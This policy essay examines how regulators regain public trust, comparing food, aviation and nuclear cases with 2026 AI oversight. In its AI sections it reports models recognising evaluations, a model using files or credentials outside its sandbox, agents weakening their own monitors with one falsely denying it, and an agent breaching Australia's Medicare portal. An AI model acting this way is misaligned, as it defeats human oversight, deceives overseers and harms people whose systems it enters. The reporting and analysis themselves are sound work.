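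The findings on procedure are more useful. Publishing the results was the most effective feature of an election audit, and it does not depend on counting votes. AI assessors cannot publish as much as election officials, since a full report on whether a model can help build a biological weapon might be dangerous. They could still publish the verdict, the identity of the tester, the length of the test and the reason for each omission. A report on an AI model could also be more credible to divided publics if a known critic of the company watched the tests and co-signed the description of what happened, even if the critic disagreed about what it meant.

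Some AI safety claims are also more like vote counts than risk ratings are. An outsider can count how many of a fixed set of dangerous requests get past a safeguard, or check whether the model on sale is the one the testers examined. A hostile auditor who repeated either check would have to report roughly the same result. A developer could pass every such check and still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe, so a label based on these checks would have to state exactly what was checked.

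In Arizona, the choice of auditor became a partisan victory. This may have led Democrats to distrust outside contractors in general, including those uninvolved in the review, even though the review confirmed the official winner. Americans do not yet have similarly fixed opinions about who should audit AI, but they could form them when a well-known auditor first takes sides in a dispute between a president and an AI company.

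## Regulators that lost trust and tried to rebuild it

Experiments can measure reactions to an invented auditor in minutes, but real regulators lose and regain trust over decades. Three official bodies gave safety assurances that proved disastrously wrong: Britain's farming ministry on beef, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the Boeing 737 MAX, and Japan's nuclear regulator on the Fukushima Daiichi power station. All three countries then changed their rules. Britain's new food regulator has earned fairly high trust. Americans kept flying, but foreign regulators stopped accepting the FAA's assurances without question. Japan created a much stricter nuclear regulator, but many people living near the country's reactors still doubt that the plants are safe.

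### Beef in Britain

Vets confirmed the first cases of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in British cattle in 1986. For most of the next decade, the government said that beef was safe to eat and that it had no evidence people could catch the disease, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

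These assurances misled people mainly by what they left out. The *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), from Lord Phillips's inquiry into BSE, found that officials never told the public that human infection had come to seem more likely, although they did not hide the growing evidence that BSE differed from scrapie, a similar disease in sheep. Some official statements also failed to mention that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses took certain precautions. People understandably concluded that BSE could not infect them. An AI safety claim could mislead in the same way if a model's risk is low only while its safeguards work and a minister simply calls it "safe".

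The precautions were weaker than people had reason to think. In February 2001 a later agriculture minister, Nick Brown, summarised the inquiry's findings for the House of Commons (Hansard 2001). Ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health. The government did not enforce the precautions vigorously enough or always tell its scientific advisers what was happening in practice, so some of their advice rested on incomplete facts. Dissenting scientists tended to meet with derision. Brown quoted Phillips's conclusion that the object of the government's communication policy "was sedation". Brown was a Labour minister describing the failures of a Conservative government, but he kept closely to the inquiry's findings.

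On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had contracted a new disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and that BSE was the likely cause. By the time of Brown's speech the disease had killed 86 people. The BSE Inquiry concluded that the earlier reassurances were a significant reason the public felt betrayed.

The redesign began long before the inquiry reported. A 1997 report by Philip James, a nutrition scientist, proposed a new food agency and set a goal of restoring public confidence within three years, according to the University of Reading's *Food Law News* (1997). The Ministry of Agriculture had been responsible for both food safety and supporting farmers and food companies. Hansard (1998) records widespread support for separating the two jobs. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) took over food safety in April 2000.

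A board, not ministers, directs the Food Standards Agency. The public can watch the board meet, in person or online, and read its papers and decisions (Food Standards Agency, *FSA Board Meetings*, 2026). According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the agency can publish any advice it wishes and reports to no specific minister, although it is accountable to Parliament through health ministers. A minister can still reject the agency's advice, but would find it hard to do so secretly.

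The agency's openness and independence both have limits. In December 2003 an MP asked how many briefings the board had held that did not appear in its papers, and the government reported 42 informal sessions since 2000 (Hansard, 2003). In 2010 the government took nutrition policy in England and some labelling duties away from the agency. A government that dislikes what a regulator publishes can therefore shrink the regulator's job while leaving its independence intact.

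The FSA also publishes unfavourable findings about businesses. In 2011 it named the meat plants that had been a "cause for concern" for more than a year (Mondaq, *O is for openness at the Food Standards Agency*, 2011). Its best-known findings are the food hygiene ratings, which run from 0 to 5 and are based on inspections by local councils. *Food and You 2 Annual Report* (Shillitoe, Clifford and Jenkins, 2026) found that 92 percent of people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland had seen the rating sticker and that 55 percent had checked a business's rating in the past year. A rating on a café door can reach people who would never watch a board meeting, but in England a café doesn't have to display a bad one.

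### The British trust figures

A survey from the agency's early days, reported by Just Food, found that 52 percent of consumers were not confident in the food safety measures then in place. The agency's chairman, John Krebs, called the share who were confident "unacceptably low". FoodNavigator's *Brits worry about other things than food safety* (2003) reported that 60 percent were confident in the agency's own role by 2002, ten points more than in 2000. *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (Atkinson, 2010) put the figure at 63 percent in March 2010. The agency's later surveys asked instead whether people trusted it to do its job.

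| Date | Confident in the FSA's role | Trust the FSA to do its job | Concerned about BSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 50% | | 61% |
| 2002 | 60% | | 45% |
| March 2010 | 63% | | 16% |
| November 2019 | | 73% | 12% |
| July–October 2020 | | 75% | |
| October 2022–January 2023 | | 78% | |
| April–July 2023 | | 69% | |
| April–July 2024 | | 69% | |
| May–August 2025 | | 79% | |

The two measures of trust cannot be combined into a single upward trend. The confidence figures cover all adults, whereas the 2019 trust figure, from the Food Standards Agency's *Public Attitudes Tracker* (2020), covers people who had heard of the agency, and the later trust figures cover people who knew at least a little about it. Small changes in a question can also greatly affect the results. A government answer in Hansard (2002) put trust among people aware of the agency at about 80 percent, but on a seven-point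 scale in March 2010, only 50 percent rated it as an organisation they could trust. Atkinson, who worked for the agency, warned against comparing the 2010 figure with earlier surveys. Bryson Purdon Social Research, which the agency hired to review its polling, noted that the early trust figures came from a separate annual survey.

Confidence rose between 2000 and 2002, when the survey question appears to have stayed the same. The new agency probably deserves some of the credit, but the epidemic in cattle had also been shrinking for years. Concern about genetically modified food fell too, from 43 to 36 percent, so people may have been becoming less worried about food in general. The agency's surveys began only when the agency did, so they cannot measure how much trust the old ministry had lost.

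Trust fell again in 2023 without a food scandal on the scale of BSE. The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, a study by the polling company Ipsos, links the timing to a general fall in trust in government and heavy news coverage of government misconduct. Most people who stopped trusting the agency said they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and active distrust never rose above 2 percent. Trust recovered in the winter after the 2024 general election. The FSA's legal independence seems to have only partly protected it from the government's reputation, perhaps because many people don't know it is independent. In 2019, 46 percent of people who had heard of the agency described it as a government department and 31 percent as an independent regulator. Both descriptions are partly correct, because the FSA is a non-ministerial government department.

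### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid and promoted the employees who did this, and under an arrangement dating from 2009 it also managed them.

The fatal weakness was MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2019 a review panel that included nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently when it certified the aircraft.

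A new 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a similar failure. Its analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It did not publish the estimate, which came out at a congressional hearing a year later. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

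China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. On 12 March the FAA still said there was no basis for grounding it, but did so on the 13th. Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft for decades, so grounding the aircraft before the FAA did was an unusually public sign of distrust.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act still lets manufacturers' employees check designs, but the FAA must approve each employee individually, and companies can be fined for improperly pressuring them. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features itself before delegating any work on them. Congress kept delegation partly because of the cost of ending it. The FAA's acting head had testified in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees.

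Foreign regulators made their own decisions about the MAX without waiting for the reform. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency reviewed the redesigned flight controls, flew its own tests, and approved the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Canada required a cockpit procedure that the FAA had not. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the aircraft only in January 2023. These regulators faced the same problem as a citizen who doubts an official assurance, but they had engineers and test pilots, and could keep the aircraft out of their airspace.

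The American public's confidence in the FAA is harder to trace, because there is no regular survey of it comparable to the British food surveys. The New York Times reported that in Boeing's polling in December 2019, 40 percent of regular fliers were unwilling to fly on the MAX. Yet US airlines carried about 4 percent more passengers in 2019 than in 2018, and the aircraft later returned to service in large numbers. Many travellers never find out which model they have booked, and on a route such as Boston to Denver they have no convenient alternative to flying. Continued use is therefore weak evidence of trust in the regulator, as it is with vaccines that schools require.

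In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The FAA acted much faster than it had in 2019. It grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and later that month capped MAX production at 38 a month, a limit it kept until October 2025. In an AP-NORC Center poll a few weeks after the blowout, 71 percent of Americans considered air travel safe. A year later, after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, the share was 64 percent. Neither figure measures trust in the FAA's certification of aircraft.

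The blowout also showed the limits of the 2020 law, because the cause was a manufacturing failure in which workers had not replaced four bolts. The following month, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit that checks designs for the FAA, but that the unit's members could still face retaliation.

### Nuclear power in Japan

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating the industry and promoting it. The government and the power companies encouraged the belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan, which critics later called the "safety myth". This belief made safety improvements awkward, because a company that built a higher sea wall would be admitting that the old one might have been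 too low.

There were warnings before the Fukushima Daiichi disaster. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted that it had falsified safety records for years, and it emerged that the regulator had passed a whistleblower's name to the company. In 2008 TEPCO's own calculations suggested that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the plant, where the defences were designed for about 6 metres. TEPCO treated the estimate as hypothetical and did not give it to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

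Four days later an earthquake and a tsunami of roughly that height cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. By then the public had also learned that the old regulator had asked power companies to plant supporters at public meetings about nuclear power, which gave anyone those meetings had reassured good reason to distrust later ones.

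In September 2012 parliament replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission of five experts attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its members with parliament's consent. The authority broadcasts its meetings online and publishes the meeting documents. In 2013 it issued much tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. No reactor could restart until it met them. The first restarted in August 2015, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2025.

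The new authority was more careful about what it promised. In 2014, when the Sendai plant passed its review, the authority's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said the plant met the standards but that he would not call it safe. This was honest, since no reactor is free of risk. But Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government justified restarts by saying the authority had confirmed the reactors' safety, so residents could reasonably ask who was vouching for the plant's safety. The authority also does not approve evacuation plans, and in 2021 a court blocked the restart of the Tokai No. 2 plant because the local plans were inadequate.

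Polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun did not find a majority for restarting reactors until February 2023, almost ten years after the new standards, when 51 percent were in favour and 42 percent against. Russia's invasion of Ukraine a year earlier had pushed up energy prices, so the increase in support looks more like tolerance of nuclear power at a time of high bills than new trust in the regulator.

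### Local consent

In practice, a Japanese power company needs local consent as well as the authority's approval to restart a reactor. By long custom, and under agreements with local governments, the company seeks the consent of the host town and the governor of the prefecture. No law gives them a veto, but companies have been unwilling to go ahead without their consent.

Two reactors at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Niigata passed the main safety review in 2017. In 2021, Japan's nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from running the plant because of serious security failures, including an employee using a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The regulator lifted the ban at the end of 2023, but the governor did not consent to a restart until November 2025, and the first reactor restarted in January 2026. In a survey by the prefecture a few months before the restart, about 60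 percent of residents thought the conditions for it had not been met, and nearly 70 percent were worried about TEPCO as the operator, a concern that better reactor rules can do little to address.

Local consent gives doubters some power without requiring them to trust the regulator, and it forces companies to answer questions that a technical review leaves out. But it has serious faults. Host communities receive subsidies and jobs from the plants, so their consent is not a neutral verdict on safety. People in the next prefecture may face much of the danger but have no say. In 2016 residents of Shiga, which adjoins the prefecture with the most reactors, won a court order to shut down a reactor that the authority had approved, but a higher court reversed it a year later. Local consent would be hard to apply to an AI model that anyone in the world can use, because it is unclear who would count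 as a neighbour.

### Separation, openness and refusal

| | Food in Britain | Aviation in the United States | Nuclear power in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the promoter | New agency outside the farming ministry | Separate in law, but Boeing staff do much of the checking | New authority outside the industry ministry |
| Openness | Public board meetings, published advice | Published orders, but much certification evidence is confidential | Meetings online, published documents |
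| Power to refuse | Can refuse or withdraw approval of meat plants | Can refuse a certificate or ground aircraft | Can refuse a restart |
| Visible use of that power | Named poor meat plants; hygiene ratings published | Grounded the MAX late in 2019, acted fast in 2024 | Barred TEPCO in 2021; first formal rejection in 2024 |
| Public response | Mostly high trust in the agency | Flying increased; trust in the FAA poorly measured | Long opposition to restarts, then a narrow majority in favour |

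Legally separating a regulator from the promoter of its industry is not enough to make it independent. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, more than twenty years before the 737 MAX crashes, but the agency still depended on Boeing's employees for knowledge of Boeing's aircraft. The separation can also weaken later. Japan originally limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years. In 2023 parliament moved the rule into a law administered by the industry ministry, so that reactors could operate past the limit to make up for years spent shut down. One of the nuclear regulator's five commissioners voted against the change.

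Both new regulators meet in public, so openness doesn't explain the difference between Britain and Japan. The Ipsos study for the Food Standards Agency describes research in six countries that found high trust in food where trust in the state made up for distrust of the industry. Britain's food agency had less distrust to make up for, since shoppers mostly trusted farmers and supermarkets. Japan's nuclear authority has to make up for distrust of TEPCO, and people who lost their homes to the last accident are still alive.

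A regulator should be more persuasive if it sometimes refuses, because approval means little from one that approves everything. Japan's nuclear authority took twelve years to formally reject a reactor restart. In November 2024 it turned down Tsuruga No. 2, which may stand above an active fault and whose owner had altered geological data in its application. The decision showed that the authority could refuse a powerful company. It is unknown whether this raised trust, and some people may have noticed the altered data more than the refusal. The FAA probably earned little credit for grounding the MAX in 2019, since dozens of countries had already grounded the plane.

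The foreign checks on the MAX are closest to what John Braithwaite meant by institutionalised distrust. European officials could carry them out without trusting the FAA any more than before, and a passenger who distrusted the FAA could take some comfort from a second approval by an agency that neither Boeing nor Congress controlled. But both agencies judged the same repairs and relied on much of the same Boeing data, so the second approval was only partly independent.

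### Few cases and many changes

Three cases are not enough to isolate the effect of any one reform. Britain changed its food regulator, its governing party and its rules on official secrecy within about four years, while the disease was disappearing. Japan changed its regulator and its technical standards together. We cannot distinguish the effect of public meetings from the effect of separating the regulator from the promoter in either country.

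The cases are also famous because the failures were extreme. Trust measured just after a disaster is likely to rise later even if the regulator changes nothing. Regulators that lost trust gradually, or that reformed before anyone died, seldom have an inquiry to record what happened. All three countries are rich democracies, and none of the crises divided the public by party as American health advice has. In Britain, which has the best figures, trust in the food agency fell by nine points and rose again by ten between 2022 and 2025 without any redesign, so a reform with a smaller effect would be very hard to detect.

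## How AI safety assurances have worked in practice

Britain's food agency has had about 25 years to earn its reputation, while assurances about powerful AI models are only a few years old. The US government first forced a developer to withdraw its models in June 2026. It gave the public almost no evidence for that decision, or for reversing it less than three weeks later. Developers publish much more, but they have disclosed some of their worst news months late, and one of the newest models treats situations as possible tests so often that its good results are weaker evidence of safety. The European Union has published its rules but keeps most of the evidence confidential.

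### Two models withdrawn and restored

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary federal review of the most capable AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A clause specifies that the order does not create any compulsory licensing.

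Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, in America or abroad, from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

Much of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. According to the company, officials offered only verbal evidence, and the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already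 known, and that other public models could find them too. It also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it made concessions that didn't help its case, including that someone would probably get around most of the safeguards eventually. It even agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and set out in law.

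Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned on 1 July. According to DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

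Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the sequence of events. In each case, the public learned of the decision from a company or the press.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How the public learned of it |
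|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners | OpenAI's announcement |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls on Anthropic's models | Anthropic's announcement, which Lutnick confirmed |
| 8 July | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | A report by Axios |

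### What an outsider could learn

These decisions showed that the government was willing to stop a release. They showed very little about whether the models were safe.

A refusal is normally more informative than an approval, but it isn't if the regulator had some other motive. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since at least February over the military's use of its models, and the Defense Department had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that officials were not seriously frightened by Fable 5 and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Nobody outside the government can confirm or rule out that view. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

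Suppose two citizens are each 50 percent sure that Fable 5 was dangerous. The first thinks the government was three times as likely to withdraw a dangerous model as a safe one, so after the order that person is 75 percent sure. The second thinks the feud would have led to the order either way, and stays at 50 percent. Neither can learn much from the models' return, because Lutnick's conditions concern Anthropic's future conduct. They do not show whether the company had fixed the problem, officials had decided it was trivial, or the two sides had simply made a deal.

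This is frustrating because outsiders could have checked the disputed claim. Given the code and the prompts, independent testers could have found out fairly quickly whether other models spotted the same flaws, which is much easier than judging the odds of a catastrophe.

The government's review also covers less than its critics or supporters sometimes imply. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The order's classified test measures hacking ability. A model could pass it and still be misaligned, or be good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The officials who cleared GPT-5.6 were therefore not claiming that it was safe in general, though many people who heard about the clearance probably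 thought they were. British ministers' assurances about beef misled people in a similar way.

Legal authority is another weak point. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export rules are a poor fit for what the Commerce Department did. The department might have had a firmer basis if it had placed the models in a specific export category, but in May 2025 Trump's officials rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the category covering them.

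Legality matters here because the government had some legitimacy to lose. About half of Americans in Verasight's June poll wanted it to have the final say in safety disputes, and Anthropic agreed with the principle. If Tyler is right that people accept decisions largely because the procedure seems fair, an unexplained order on a Friday evening was a poor use of that goodwill. Critics on both the right and the left objected. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the voluntary programme a de facto involuntary licensing system.

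### The unpublished framework

At a meeting on 4 August, the White House showed its finished framework for the voluntary review to AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It had no plans to publish the framework, Forlini (2026) reported that day. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

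Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, had to sue for the Trump administration's AI testing framework, the framework's legal authority and the names of the participating companies, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government first released 132 pages of records. The AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In September the two sides agreed on a narrower search. But the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

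The refusal came with an index of the withheld records that is more informative than most of the official statements. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, naming the partners cleared for early access to a model. The earliest is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release. The only record the government identified on the framework's legal authority is a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

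Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train their models to do well on it, and attackers might learn from the questions. The government also says the partner lists come from the companies' confidential customer lists. These reasons don't explain why the public can't know which models the government has reviewed or what law allows it to hold them back. In August, a group of senators proposed a compromise in a U.S. Senate letter (2026). They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

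Secrecy is especially risky when trust already divides by party. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but Democrats who suspect it cannot check, and Republicans will be in the same position under the next Democratic president. In Jaffe's election experiment, secrecy also lowered people's confidence. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped lead, the groups predicted that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. No poll has yet tested that prediction on the framework itself.

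The one federal body that had been publishing test results may also have lost some of its independence. The Commerce Department's testing centre had released evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. In June, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre, the Republican senator Ted Budd cited reports in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that it had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The CDC's recent history suggests White House involvement will make it harder to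 keep the trust of whichever party is out of power.

### Models that suspect a test

Publishing the government's results would also help less than it would have a few years ago. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

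Test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave at work if the model can recognize when it is being tested. For example, a model might break its rules in 25 percent of real jobs but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, it will misbehave in a quarter of the remaining 4 percent, and testers will see a failure rate of 1 percent. A model that broke its rules 1 percent of the time everywhere would get the same score, even though the first model is 25 times as likely to misbehave on the job.

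Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic had tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The drop could mean that the model behaves much better, or it could partly mean that the model is better at spotting this sort of test. Anthropic said that the model's suspicions that it was being tested made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

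The 96 percent figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested, and a well-behaved model could suspect a test without acting any differently. If a model suspected a test almost as often during ordinary work, such as answering customers' emails, it would have much the same reason to behave well there, and its test results would be a better guide to its ordinary behavior. Comparing the two rates would therefore be more useful to the public than seeing either one alone.

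Suspecting that it is being tested can make a model less careful. If it wrongly thinks nothing is at stake, it may do things it would otherwise avoid. The instructions in Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests wrongly implied that nothing was at stake.

Some public doubt about good behaviour in tests is reasonable, and isn't a sign of ignorance about how the tests work, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. This test awareness means that a good result should change people's minds less, whatever they thought beforehand, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A trusting person and a suspicious one can therefore read the same system card and disagree as much as before. Other evidence is less affected. For example, when human testers spend weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, the number of successful attacks depends much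 less on whether the model behaves differently in tests.

### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

As tests become less informative, how models behave in ordinary use matters more, and usually only the developer can see it. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

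Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

That admission is a good sign, because a company interested only in appearances would have stopped at "benign". Petersen's vaccine experiment also suggests that specific bad news can raise trust in whoever gives it.

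The number of published cases of misbehavior is a poor measure of safety. Suppose one developer's agents misbehave 100 times in a year, and the developer finds and publishes half of the cases. A second developer's agents misbehave 400 times, but it searches less thoroughly and publishes only 5 percent. The first reports 50 cases and the second reports 20. A newspaper that ranked them by published cases would make the safer and more honest company look worse, and would give both a reason to search less carefully. The counts will be hard to interpret until outsiders can check how each company searches its records.

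The case that most damaged OpenAI's reputation was probably in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

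People may forgive a small breach more easily than months of silence about it. A government that doesn't know about a breach can't look for stolen data, close the gap or warn anyone affected. Delay in telling the public is sometimes justified, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed invites others to use it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, but they tell the maker straight away. The failure in Australia was the delay in telling the government.

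The delay could mean that OpenAI knew and kept quiet, or that it took months to notice what its own agent had done. Either dishonesty or incompetence would be a reason to trust the company's other assurances less. Slow detection is a realistic possibility, as Anthropic's missed batch of transcripts shows, and it would be the more worrying explanation for anyone relying on developers to report what their models do after release.

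OpenAI deserves some credit for its disclosures, because without them outsiders would know far less about how agents fail. It would deserve more if it had committed in advance to a deadline for disclosure. A developer that chooses what to reveal and when can disclose only the cases that suit it, and a sceptic cannot tell whether OpenAI has done so.

### Europe's public rules and private reports

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice describing how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

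Under the code, a developer has five days from learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model to send a first report to the Commission's AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. These deadlines would help officials judge whether a report was late, but they would not have guaranteed Australia an early warning, because the reports go to European authorities rather than to the victim, and the time is counted only from when the developer learns of the problem.

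Developers in Europe still do most of the checking. They test their own models and send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Before then it had to rely more on developers' goodwill. PPC Land notes that the Commission did not confirm an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos until 1 June, well after the model's April launch and the day before Trump signed the American order.

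Europeans can read the rules, the legal authority for them, and the penalties for breaking them, but it is harder to learn how a particular model did. Under the code, developers are expected to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive material. The full reports stay with the AI Office. Europeans and Americans learn most of what they know about a model's risks from the system card its developer chose to publish.

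The AI Office is also less separate from the industry's promoters than Britain's food agency or Japan's nuclear authority. It is part of the Commission, which is trying to build up a European AI industry, and it runs programmes for that purpose. Its enforcement powers are four months old, so people have little record of refusals or mistakes to judge it by.

Europe could give Americans who distrust their own government a second opinion, as foreign aviation regulators did on the 737 MAX. But those regulators announced and explained their decisions, and a confidential report in Brussels cannot reassure the American public. The American framework may also limit what foreign testers can see. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does,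 the British institute that warned about test awareness could lose early access to the American models it most needs to examine.

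## Designs for AI oversight, compared under low trust

People who distrust the US government can learn little from its secret review of AI models, and Europe keeps most of its evidence confidential too. Several proposed designs would give outsiders more evidence. Those that depend least on any one president or company would probably be the most acceptable to distrustful groups, but few of them could stop a model's release. A federal agency could, but every presidential election would put its credibility at risk.

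### Private auditors

Developers could hire outside firms to check their safety claims, much as companies hire accountants to check their books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance such an audit could offer.

A level 1 audit usually takes a few weeks. The auditors test one system, see a little internal information and take most of the company's statements at face value. METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 would count as level 1 at most. At level 2, auditors spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, interviewing staff and confirming that the model on sale is the one they examined. At level 3, the audit lasts years and auditors can examine anything in the company. At level 4, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat, so they add surprise inspections, tamper-evident computer records and several teams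 that do not rely on one another.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 at least $1 million, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for every developer near the state of the art and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was not yet feasible.

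People who distrust AI companies mostly fear deception, which audits at levels 1 and 2 are unlikely to catch. Brundage and colleagues concede that even level 3 would not satisfy someone who thinks the company would take any chance to cheat, at least when the stakes are very high. The audits firms can do today would therefore mainly reassure people who already think the developer is honest but might be careless.

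The public would not see much of the evidence either. The developer's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary of what the auditors examined, the level of assurance and the conclusions, along with the auditors' statement that the summary was fair. Usefully, the certificate would lapse if the model or its safeguards changed materially.

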